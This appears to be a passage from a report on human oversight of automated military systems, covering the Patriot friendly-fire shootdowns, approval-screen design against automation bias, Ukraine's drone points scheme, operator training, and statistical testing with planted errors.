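The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning it was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. According to the published summary, the crew launched the missile, but the summary doesn't give the firing mode. The Tornado case is therefore better evidence about training and missing information than about automatic fire.

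The mode clearly mattered in the next shootdown. After the Tornado, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but with the batteries in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

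The standby arrangement was an improvised confirmation step, and it failed because the director understood "ready" as "prepare", but it made the machine fire. As with the steering on the McCain, the person giving the order didn't have the system's mode in mind. A better screen would have shown "fire at track 12" instead of "ready" whenever the system was in automatic mode.

U.S. Central Command instead concluded that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It also described how two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed. But *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together could interfere with each other and create false missile tracks when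 they followed the same aircraft. If the same interference misleads two batteries, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. A screen that reports "confirmed by a second battery" should therefore also show whether the second battery had an independent source.

In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. Nobody was hurt. This is why *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, while the Army counts two in 11.

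### What the inquiries blamed

American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that Central Command found the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. Central Command also decided against any discipline in the F/A-18 case. But Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the director had done what the Army had trained him to do.

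The Army's own review of training was harsher on the institution. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that the review criticized "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened.

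The Defense Science Board also criticized the electronic query system. The system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board found the operating protocol "largely automatic" and called for more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

*Machine Failing* traces the trouble to the way the Pentagon bought the software. Contractors built to a fixed specification and tested it with operators only near the end, when it was too late to change the design. The same thing had happened with the Aegis display on the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, one of its engineers in the 1970s, shouted at his boss over the need to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the specification in one meeting of a few hours. An approval step needs testing with operators while designers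 can still move or remove it.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defense accidents, argues that the label "human error" protects the automation from scrutiny. This is a fair criticism of the proposed reprimand, but a less fair one of the Patriot inquiries as a whole, which found fault with rules, codes, training and software.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that this approval could easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. The crews had no more missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. By 2017, Army instructors were teaching crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley reported that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

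A rule that allows automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and requires consent for everything else protects aircraft only when the software correctly classifies them as aircraft. It wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the software had already classified the false track as a ballistic missile.

### Five remedies for a hasty click

The approval step can require the user to examine the evidence and record a judgment before the software shows its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a buyer who relies on a satisfaction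 survey may remove the most useful step.

Having the user judge first isn't enough by itself. In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people answered first but usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The software should therefore keep a record of the first judgment and treat a disagreement as a reason for another look or a second reviewer. Letting the user simply switch answers loses most of the benefit of judging first.

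**Showing evidence against.** The Navy's TADMUS prototype had a panel that showed evidence against an assessment. Officers liked it, but nobody measured its effect separately. On the Patriot display, a similar panel might have read, "No reply to query. Second query unavailable: codes not loaded. Battery has no wide air picture." All of this was true before the crew fired at the Tornado. The software can't list objections its designers didn't anticipate, so the panel should also show which checks nobody has made.

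**Offering several options.** A choice between striking, looking again and waiting reminds the user that a strike isn't the only possible response, while a choice between three weapons to strike with does not. There is little direct evidence that listing options prevents mistaken approvals, and the experienced naval officers in the TADMUS research seldom compared options. Two or three options that differ in kind are probably enough.

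Rejecting should be as easy as approving. If "approve" is one tap and "reject" opens a form, a busy operator has a reason to approve. Patriot's automatic mode was an extreme case, because approval took no action and the operator had only seconds to reject. Any demand for a written reason should apply to both buttons or neither. The case for this design rests mostly on common sense, but it adds no time and can save some. Easy rejection is also risky, because a careless tap could let a real missile through.

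The best argument for adding a delay where an error can't be undone is the British finding that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. A delay is most useful when new information will arrive during it, such as another radar reading or a reply from headquarters. Otherwise, users may just watch the timer run down.

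The times in this table are assumptions for a single drone strike.

| Remedy | Time added | Strength of the evidence | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | 8 seconds | Moderate, from experiments outside the military | The user can see the target for themselves |
| Evidence against | 5 seconds | Weak, because nobody has isolated its effect | Some checks are missing or out of date |
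| Several options | 4 seconds | Weak | Another look is possible |
| Equal rejection | None | Weak, but the remedy is nearly free | Always |
| Delay before an irreversible act | 3 seconds or more | Moderate, from the Tornado inquiry | New information is on its way |

### When explanations raise misplaced trust

An explanation seems an obvious addition to an approval screen, but it takes time to read and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

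In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of simulated drone searches to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced viewers believed a person was there.

In two other recordings, two drones reported events at once. Of the online workers who saw brief explanations, 64% understood both drones' actions, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. Each worker watched one of five recordings, so about 16 people saw each, and the difference comes to two or three people. Every version included some explanation, so the experiment can't support the researchers' conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse.

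In one study, when a single drone reported something, more than 80% of the online workers looked at its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported at once, only about 20% looked at both videos. An approval screen should therefore present one decision at a time wherever the mission allows.

The researchers showed the detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low, so that users had less to read. This saves time but gives users the least help when the software is wrong but its confidence is high.

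Explanations can also reduce misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. They followed wrong answers less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. This suggests that an explanation on an approval screen should help the user check the software's answer. For example, an arrow pointing to the supposed missile tube in the live video lets the user see in a second or two if the tube is actually a log, while the text "Launcher, because of its shape and heat" only gives them another reason to believe the software.

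The live video has to stay on screen, though. Some of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's participants looked at still pictures in the explanation box instead of the video stream, so they judged the software by pictures it had selected.

### The friendly screen as a moral buffer

Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who also led the replanning experiment with unmanned vehicles, sees a danger in making approval pleasant. In *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004), she argues that an interface can distance users psychologically from the harm they cause. She draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people were more willing to give what they thought were electric shocks when they couldn't see the victim. A weapon screen also hides the victim, and if it looks like office software, the user may approve a strike in the same frame of mind as when editing a spreadsheet.

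She also argues that when the software recommends the strike, the user can feel that the computer made the decision, and so feel less responsible for checking it.

In *Toys and Play, Weapons and Warfare*, Berger extends the worry to the gamepad. She cites scholars who argue that war games train the body to react automatically, and she describes how the U.S. Army's recruiting game showed a player's death as a small red circle, after which the player immediately came back to life. But she also cites research showing that even children can tell pretend actions from real ones. A trained drone operator is unlikely to forget that the target is real, but there is a more plausible risk that little on the screen will bring it to mind.

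People usually answer Cummings by citing studies of drone crews, which indicate that working through a screen doesn't protect people from distress. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 U.S. Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found similar rates of mental health problems.

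That refutes the claim that remote killing feels like a game to the people who do it, but Cummings's argument could still be right. Distress measured months later can't show how carefully someone checked before approving. Drone crews may also watch a person for hours and then see the strike's aftermath on video. A staff officer who approves an icon on a map may do neither, so the buffer could be much stronger for the officer than for the crew.

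A designer can easily make the screen plainer by labeling the button "strike this vehicle" instead of "accept" and placing it beside a current image and the number of people thought to be nearby. Showing approvers the results afterward might also make them more careful, but it could expose more people to the kind of images that distress drone crews. Neither change has the kind of evidence that supports judging first.

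### Points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine has gone beyond user-friendly interfaces by adding a points system. Its drone units upload video of their strikes, officials check it, and each confirmed hit earns the unit points. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, an online store, and the government pays for the order.

Politico reported in spring 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points and that 43 points bought a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone. The government changes the values as its priorities change. By late 2025 it had raised the reward for killing an infantryman from 6 points to 12, and it gave 120 points for helping to capture one alive.

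The scheme gives successful crews more equipment and lets them choose what they need, whereas a central office might have sent everyone the same drone. It also gives commanders a large collection of verified strike videos. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August, and that they had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September. Because so many units were joining, the casualty total doesn't measure how much the points themselves added.

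Some soldiers who spoke to the BBC in July 2025 found the scheme useful and fair. Others complained that units argued over credit for hits or, to collect points, attacked vehicles that were already disabled. One objected to turning death into profit. Defenders reply that an army short of drones has to ration them, and that confirmed results are a better basis than a commander's connections. The high reward for prisoners also gives crews a reason to accept a surrender.

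The case for rationing is strong, but the score can also influence the decision to approve a strike. Crews earn points for a correct strike but none for correctly holding fire, so a crew that can't tell which side a soldier is on has a small material incentive to decide he is Russian. Officials check the video only after the strike, so they can refuse the points but can't prevent the attack.

Ukraine could reduce this pressure without giving up the scheme. Units could lose points for a strike without a recorded identification, and earn points for finding that a reported target was friendly, civilian or already destroyed. Ukraine's new mission logs, which include misses, would help with this.

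### Redesigning a one-click screen

Suppose software analyzes drone video and recommends either sending a camera drone for a closer look or attacking. Both recommendations appear on the same card, which shows "Launcher 92%" above a large green "accept" button. The operator can accept in three seconds, two to read the label and one to tap, but rejecting takes 12 seconds because it requires opening a menu, choosing a reason and confirming.

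The redesigned screen leaves requests for a camera drone almost as they were, because the operator can call the drone back. It just adds an equally large "reject" button. An attack now goes through these steps:

1. The live video appears without the software's label, and the operator chooses "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell" (8 seconds).
2. The software's label appears (2 seconds to read), with the strongest evidence against it and any missing checks (5 seconds).
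3. The operator compares three options: strike, look again or wait (4 seconds).
4. The operator taps "strike this vehicle" or "reject", which are the same size (1 second).
5. After "strike", the order waits while the video stays on screen beside a cancel button (3 seconds).

Approving an attack now takes 23 seconds, up from 3. If 80 of every 100 recommendations are for a camera and 20 are for an attack, approving all 100 takes 11 minutes 40 seconds, compared with 5 minutes on the old screen. Applying all five steps to the camera requests as well would raise the total to more than 38 minutes, mostly to prevent mistakes that the operator could reverse.

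If the operator and the software disagree about four of the 20 attacks, and the operator watches another minute of video for each, the total rises to 15 minutes 40 seconds. The extra four minutes are worthwhile because they go to the targets most in doubt.

Sometimes an operator has only ten seconds, for example when a launcher is about to fire. The screen can then drop the first judgment, the list of options and the final wait, but keep the evidence against the strike and the equal buttons. This short version takes eight seconds, and the operator or the unit's rules should decide when to use it. If the software decides, a vehicle that it wrongly labels as an urgent threat will get the shortest check.

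## Choosing and training the operators

According to The London Economic, Air Marshal Greg Bagwell, a British drone commander, wanted the Royal Air Force to recruit teenagers "straight out of the PlayStation bedroom". In experiments, frequent gamers tend to steer drones better and feel less strain, but there is little evidence that they make better decisions, and some may trust the software too much.

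Cost is one reason for the interest in gamers. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, put the cost of training a pilot at about $1 million. Some U.S. Navy drones required a pilot, but the ten-week course for the smaller Shadow drone took enlisted people who had never flown and cost about a third as much.

### What carries over from games

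Gamers' skill with the controls carries over best. In *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues had 51 people who had never handled a drone fly a simulated quadcopter through 24 exercises, using a real handheld controller. The 22 who played games for at least five hours a week finished faster, made fewer errors and reported less workload than the other 29. Some of the gamers may play a lot because they were already good with a controller, so the result doesn't show that gaming taught them the skill.

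Gamers also have an advantage in some supervisory work. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress*, Lin, Wohleber and colleagues (2015) had 101 people spend an hour at a simulated station for several drones. Those with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task and felt less distress and worry. They also trusted the automation more when the work was demanding. Women did as well as men with similar gaming experience.

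The evidence on decisions is weaker. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, showed 60 people a 33-minute video of a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The video paused 21 times, and each time people had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses, such as leaving the drone to its software or taking over. They also rated their confidence in each choice.

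| Group (15 people each) | Correct decisions out of 21 | Average confidence out of 10 | Correlation of confidence with accuracy, riskiest decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming or flying experience | 13.5 | 7.0 | −0.10 |
| Gamers | 14.8 | 8.2 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 | 7.6 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 8.6 | 0.04 |

Both groups of pilots got slightly more decisions right than the gamers, although the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The London Economic nevertheless reported that the gamers had outperformed qualified pilots. Gamers were significantly more confident than people with no experience, but gamers and people with no experience had the same average score on the seven riskiest decisions.

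Wheatcroft and colleagues describe the gamers as less overconfident because of the last column, where a higher number means people were surer when right than when wrong. But the groups didn't differ significantly on this measure either, and each person's figure is based on only seven decisions. The gamers also averaged about 22 years old and the professional pilots 46, so age could account for some of the differences.

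Fast reactions matter less for operating many kinds of drone than the gaming argument implies. When Pagan and colleagues compared the abilities that experts considered important for Navy drone operators, dependability ranked first of 42 and reaction time ranked 38th. Hand-eye coordination was important for pilots of crewed aircraft but wasn't on the list for drone operators, probably because they directed many of these drones by pointing and clicking.

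The list would probably look different for small attack drones that people steer by hand. Even there, gaming may not be the best preparation. Baker reports in *Marines say the best attack drone pilots might be dirt bikers* that leaders of a U.S. Marine drone school expected young gamers to have an edge, but an officer said some of the best operators were dirt bikers or boaters. This is an instructor's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests recruiters should test people on the drone itself instead of asking what games they play.

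An hour in a simulator also can't predict how someone will cope with killing. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites preliminary evidence that operators who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than those who only watch.

### An experiment on gamers and trust

*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that gamers trust automation too much. Clare's earlier thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), contains the details.

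Forty-eight students and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), aged 18 to 32, each ran two 20-minute missions with four simulated vehicles. They had to search an area, track ten moving targets and destroy hostile ones when the rules allowed. An automated scheduler assigned tasks to the vehicles. Operators could create search tasks and request a new plan, but they couldn't assign a vehicle to a task directly.

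The scheduler was good but imperfect. Always following it would have covered 56.2% of the area, while the operators averaged 63.0%. They did worse than if they had followed it in 16 of the 96 missions, so the benefit of intervening depended on how well they did it.

Before the missions, Clare used priming to try to change how much people trusted the scheduler. One group of 16 read favorable comments from earlier users, another read complaints and a third read nothing. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) gives examples, including a favorable comment that the system was easy to use and a complaint about decisions that the user didn't always understand.

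Every two minutes during a mission, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 in a small window. The main measure of performance was the share of the area they covered. Clare also recorded how many targets they found, how long they tracked them and how many they destroyed by mistake.

The favorable comments raised trust, but the complaints didn't significantly lower it compared with reading nothing. Across all 48 people, the comments didn't affect the area covered.

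Clare looked separately at the 18 people who played games at least weekly. At the start, they trusted the scheduler more than the other participants did. The five gamers who had read complaints covered 66.0% of the area, and the six who had read favorable comments covered 59.6%. This difference is the 10% gain reported in the paper's abstract. The gamers who had read complaints asked for new plans more often, spent less time on each and created more search tasks.

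### How far the result carries

The 10% is the difference between gamers pushed toward distrust and gamers pushed toward trust. Neither group differed significantly from the seven gamers who read nothing, so a commander can't assume that warning an ordinary group of gamers would bring the same gain.

This result also comes from just 11 people. If the comments had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Clare predicted a gain of about this size before the experiment, which supports his case, but he predicted it for everyone and found it only among gamers.

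The complaints may also have done harm. People destroyed a target by mistake in 14 missions, and 11 of those were by the group that had read complaints. This group was also slower to answer two of the five messages that tested spare attention. Clare thinks they may have been too busy to notice a rule against firing. Among gamers alone, the groups didn't differ significantly in these mistakes, but there were only five missions to compare.

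More intervention helped because this scheduler left room for improvement. With a better scheduler, the same habit could waste time or spoil a good plan. The gamers in Cummings's replanning experiment did well while cooperating with the software.

According to Defense One's *New mission simulator tests potential drone operators based on personality info* (2017), a Navy medical research unit considered a predisposition to trust technology important in selecting drone operators, because operators who lose trust override the drone and fly it less effectively. But Clare's best performers reported fairly low trust throughout. Recruiters should therefore look for people whose trust depends on how well the machine has performed, rather than people who are generally trusting or skeptical.

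Games and automation have changed a lot since 2013, and only five of Clare's 48 subjects had served in the military. The experiment is a good reason to check whether gamers in a new course accept too much from the automation, but it doesn't justify rejecting gamers or giving every recruit a list of complaints.

### Training people to catch the machine's mistakes

The effect of Clare's priming on trust had worn off by the end of the experiment, when the three groups no longer differed. People probably need practice to change their behavior for months.

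Training should include failures of the automation, so that operators can adjust their trust in it before a real mission. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although many still didn't check everything. Clare's results also support this kind of training, because his weakest performers started with too much trust and lowered it too late in the mission to recover.

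Ordinary practice may not show trainees enough of a decision aid's mistakes. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a trainee who sees 40 recommendations will meet two mistakes on average, and about one trainee in eight will meet none. An instructor could make ten of the 40 recommendations wrong. Trainees should then learn the real error rate and practice at that rate, because otherwise they may finish the course rejecting good advice.

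**Feedback on one's own errors.** Trainees should see how many wrong recommendations they accepted and how many correct ones they rejected. Without this feedback, they have as little chance to adjust their trust as the people who followed Holbrook's random robot. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. That supports having an instructor review each trainee's errors with them, though the experiment doesn't test such reviews directly.

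The standard that operators are compared with has to be achievable. Clare showed half his subjects a graph comparing their progress with that of strong earlier performers. They covered no more ground than people who saw a lower target, and they were 30% less confident afterward. Delaying the graph may also hurt performance. When it ran two minutes late, people correctly updated 53% of the unknown targets they had found, compared with 71% when it was current. The delay didn't affect the area they covered, and Clare couldn't explain the difference in updates.

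**Rehearsing without the aid** may help operators catch its mistakes, because a person who can't do the task alone has nothing to check the machine against. Skill may be one reason the West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians, but that is only indirect evidence for this kind of practice.

**Teaching where the software is weak.** Clare's subjects often lost trust when the scheduler sent a vehicle somewhere unexpected, although the scheduler may have been allowing for fuel or speed. A general warning wouldn't have helped them tell a sensible detour from a mistake. With a specific warning, such as "The software confuses trucks with launchers in forests", an operator knows when to look harder. Teaching specific weaknesses is sensible, but the evidence that it reduces errors is weaker than the evidence for practice with failures.

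Current military courses cover some of this. Wheatcroft and colleagues list tactics, threats, weapons and sensors among the subjects for operators of large drones. Patriot crews were learning to question their system by 2017, and the Army is planning its eight-hour course for Maven users. Learning to operate the software could fill all eight hours, so a commander should ask how many wrong recommendations trainees see and how many they accept.

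### Lost skills and quiet shifts

Automation can also weaken the skills people need when it fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments.

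For a drone operator, the equivalent skill is knowing where six drones are after the map freezes. A refresher that only has the operator steer one drone by hand wouldn't train that skill.

Boredom is harder to train for. Pagan and colleagues describe long shifts, some overnight, in which hours of waiting are followed by short bursts of intense activity. The experiments on gamers don't show who copes best with this, because Lin's subjects worked for an hour and Clare's for two 20-minute missions. Games also keep players busy, while an operator may have nothing to do for hours as a drone flies to a distant area.

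In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran a four-hour simulation that needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. People were distracted almost half the time. But the second-best performer, who was distracted for nearly a third of the session, scored only 1% below the best because he kept returning to the screen at intervals. Teaching operators to make regular, complete checks is therefore probably more useful than ordering them to stare at a quiet display. Units can also rotate operators before their attention fades.

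### A short training sequence

In this sequence, trainees work unaided first so that they form their own judgment before they see the machine's output. The number of cases is only a starting point.

| Step | What the trainee does | Measure that shows it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work alone | Identifies vehicles in live video with the software off | Accuracy on new cases within the time the job allows |
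| 2. Learn the weak spots | Studies the software's known errors, then predicts which of 20 new images it will get wrong | More correct predictions than before the lesson |
| 3. Practice with failures | Reviews 40 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and video in which the software has missed some vehicles | Wrong recommendations accepted, correct ones rejected, and vehicles missed |
| 4. Review the errors | Replays each mistake with an instructor, then tries 40 new cases | A fall in wrong acceptances and missed vehicles, with no rise in correct recommendations rejected |
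| 5. Work a quiet shift | Supervises for a full shift with few events and the software's real error rate | Errors and response times no worse in the last hour than in the first |
| 6. Return after a month | Repeats step 1 with new cases, then locates every drone after the map freezes | Accuracy close to the first result, and every drone located |

In steps 3 and 4, trainees should also rate their confidence in each decision. A trainee who is equally confident when right and when wrong won't know when to ask for a second look, even if their overall score is good.

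A poor result in step 5 needs a different remedy from poor results in the other steps. If most trainees slow down in the last hour, the unit should shorten the shift before sending anyone back to class.

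## Testing the system and watching it in service

Even well-trained crews can miss the machine's mistakes, so a force has to test crew and machine together before relying on them. It also has to keep checking them in service, because software, conditions and habits change. User ratings, task scores and speed are the easiest to measure, but all three can look good even when serious mistakes go uncaught.

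### A display that officers liked but struggled to use

*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) reports a test of the later version of the TADMUS prototype, the Navy display that followed the Vincennes disaster. Twelve officers who had stood watch in a warship's combat center used the display on two monitors with a mouse, without any training on it. They read 23 short tasks aloud and tried to carry them out. One task was to work out whether a track was close enough to fire its weapons.

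The targets were 90% of tasks completed, 90% of ease ratings at "somewhat easy" or better, and 90% of satisfaction ratings at "somewhat satisfied" or better. The display met only the satisfaction target. All 12 officers said they enjoyed working with it.

The 12 officers completed 84% of the tasks overall, but ten of the 23 tasks had completion rates below 90%. Nobody could identify the range of map sizes, which hardly matters. More seriously, six officers couldn't correctly identify the potential threats, which was a large part of the display's purpose. Some had expected threats to be red and found them yellow. One objected that every track in the Gulf is a potential threat, so the wording of the task may explain some of the failures. With only 12 people, the true failure rate for this task could be from about 21% to 79%, and even 21% would be too high.

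Officers sometimes completed a task without understanding it. One task included clicking an entry that read "change CIWS to auto/ready", where CIWS is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship at short range. Eleven of the 12 officers completed the task, but they disagreed about what the click had done. One thought it set the gun to automatic, another thought it was only a reminder, and a third expected the action to follow once the target came within range. Five years later, confusion over the word "ready" had fatal results on the Patriot system.

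Schmorrow notes that usability tests overemphasize first-time use. Trained officers would probably have done better in the study. It also left out decision-making, so it can't show whether officers would have caught bad advice.

### Crews that shot well but did the work by hand

The U.S. Army had almost the opposite result at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, where soldiers in a crewed vehicle worked with armed robotic vehicles in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues combined gunnery scores with trust questionnaires and an analysis of what crew members said to one another.

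The crews often reached qualifying scores, but their trust was low to moderate. They chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to use the new technology, even after substantial training. The scores may therefore reflect the soldiers' skill more than the automation. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers held back because the technology was new to them and still at an early stage. Their caution may have been sensible. To judge whether they trusted the automation too little, an evaluator would need to know how often it was right on the tasks they took over.

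Crews that performed better spoke more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing. Recording speech is attractive because it doesn't interrupt the crew. But formal speech may just be a habit of experienced crews, so ordering a weak crew to talk that way might not improve its shooting.

Speed is an even weaker measure, because a crew that approves everything unread will always be the fastest.

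### Four outcomes and two error rates

A better test records what the crew did when the software's advice was right and when it was wrong. In a hypothetical example, a crew reviews 1,000 recommendations from software that is right 90% of the time.

| | Crew followed the advice | Crew rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Advice was wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
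| **Total** | **885** | **115** | **1,000** |

The two error rates come from separate rows:

- **Wrong advice accepted:** 30 ÷ 100 = 30%. This measures automation bias, in the form of errors of commission.
- **Correct advice rejected:** 45 ÷ 900 = 5%. This measures algorithm aversion.

Dividing the 30 by all 1,000 recommendations would give 3%, which sounds much safer but mostly reflects how rarely the software was wrong. The raw figures for the West Point cadets had the same problem.

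The crew made the right decision 925 times, compared with 900 for the software alone. A second crew that also followed 885 recommendations, but chose them at random, would be right only about 810 times. Testing the software alone would give a score of 90% for both crews, even though the first does better than the software and the second does worse. The evaluator should also test people without the software to see whether it helps them.

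The table doesn't separate people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the software from the start, so wherever time allows, the test should record people's own judgment before they see the software's. The table also leaves out anything the software failed to flag. If the video contains 20 launchers that the software hasn't marked and the crew finds 12, the crew has missed 40% of them. That omission rate should have its own pass mark.

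### Planting errors without warning

To fill in the bottom row of the table, the examiner has to know which advice is wrong, and so usually plants errors in it.

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues studied 28 people who directed simulated drones after a tornado. The participants looked for survivors and sent them supplies, using four drones in some missions and eight in others. The software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good suggestions and poor ones that might take a drone out of the search area or through smoke. Nobody had told the participants that the quality would vary.

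The software recorded whether people opened a suggested path before accepting or rejecting it, responded without opening it, or ignored it for a minute. This is more informative than a count of approvals, because someone who accepts a good path without opening it is right only by luck.

The heavier workload led to significantly worse rescue results. Participants also updated a trust rating throughout the mission, and they behaved more trustingly when it was high. But in the study of Army aviators, stated trust didn't predict how much they used the automation. Ratings that people update as they work may measure trust better than questionnaires do, but a direct comparison would be needed to test that.

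The poor advice came in blocks that took up half the mission time. A real decision aid should be wrong much less often, and people check less when mistakes are rare, so an acceptance test should scatter a few errors among many correct recommendations. The errors should be ones the software actually makes, and users should be able to catch them with the information on screen, because otherwise the test measures luck. Some correct recommendations should look odd, or the test won't detect users who reject anything unfamiliar.

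The examiner can add four further tests to the same simulation.

| Subject | What the examiner does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks what track 12 is, whether it is climbing and where it will be in two minutes | Share of answers that match the simulator's data |
| Workload | Asks for ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and sends routine radio questions during the run | Ratings, and the delay before each reply |
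| Degraded data | Delays positions by five minutes, cuts a video feed or adds fog | Both error rates, and how long the crew takes to notice |
| Fatigue | Plants errors in the first and last hours of a full night shift | The change in the same crew's error rates |

Frozen-screen questions can show that a crew made the right decisions without understanding the situation. Crews also learn from them what the examiner cares about, so the questions and their timing should vary. The radio questions are a check on the workload ratings, because people can underrate their own workload, as the commanders of the large drone swarms did.

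Early runs should change one condition at a time so that the examiner knows what caused a problem. A final run should combine fatigue with bad data, since operators will face both on a night shift in fog.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a buyer wants to show with 95% confidence that users accept fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations. If the true rate were exactly 5%, users would have a 95% chance of catching each planted error. Their chance of catching all of them would be 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each error:

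- 58 errors: 0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%
- 59 errors: 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

Users who accept 5% or more of errors have less than a 5% chance of catching all the errors in a test of 59, the smallest number for which this is true. If they catch all 59, the buyer can claim with 95% confidence that they accept fewer than 5%.

If users miss one of the 59 planted errors, the buyer can't be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below 5%, because it could be as high as about 7.8%. A test that allows one miss needs 93 planted errors, and the buyer has to choose that test in advance. If an examiner plants 59, sees one miss and then adds 34 more, users with a true miss rate of 5% get two chances to pass, and their chance of passing rises from under 5% to about 7.5%.

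Good crews can also fail the smallest test. The last column of this table shows how often users would pass if they accepted only one wrong recommendation in 100.

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance that these good users pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

All these numbers assume independent trials. Ten errors caught by one careful operator are weaker evidence than one error caught by each of ten operators, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1.

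If six operators each face ten planted errors and r is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 60 trials count as only about 21 independent ones. Even if the operators caught every error, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 13%. With ten errors each, the buyer would need 17 operators to match 59 independent trials. The correction is approximate, and the buyer has to guess r until some results are in.

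The most efficient design tests many people for a short time each. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, a test with 59 errors needs 1,180 recommendations. At a minute each, that is almost 20 hours of reviewing, or 20 minutes each for 59 operators. Some operators should get no errors and some two, so that nobody learns to look for exactly one. Short sessions can't test fatigue, however, so a claim about crews at the end of a night shift needs a separate test at that time, with another 59 errors.

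### What the rules require

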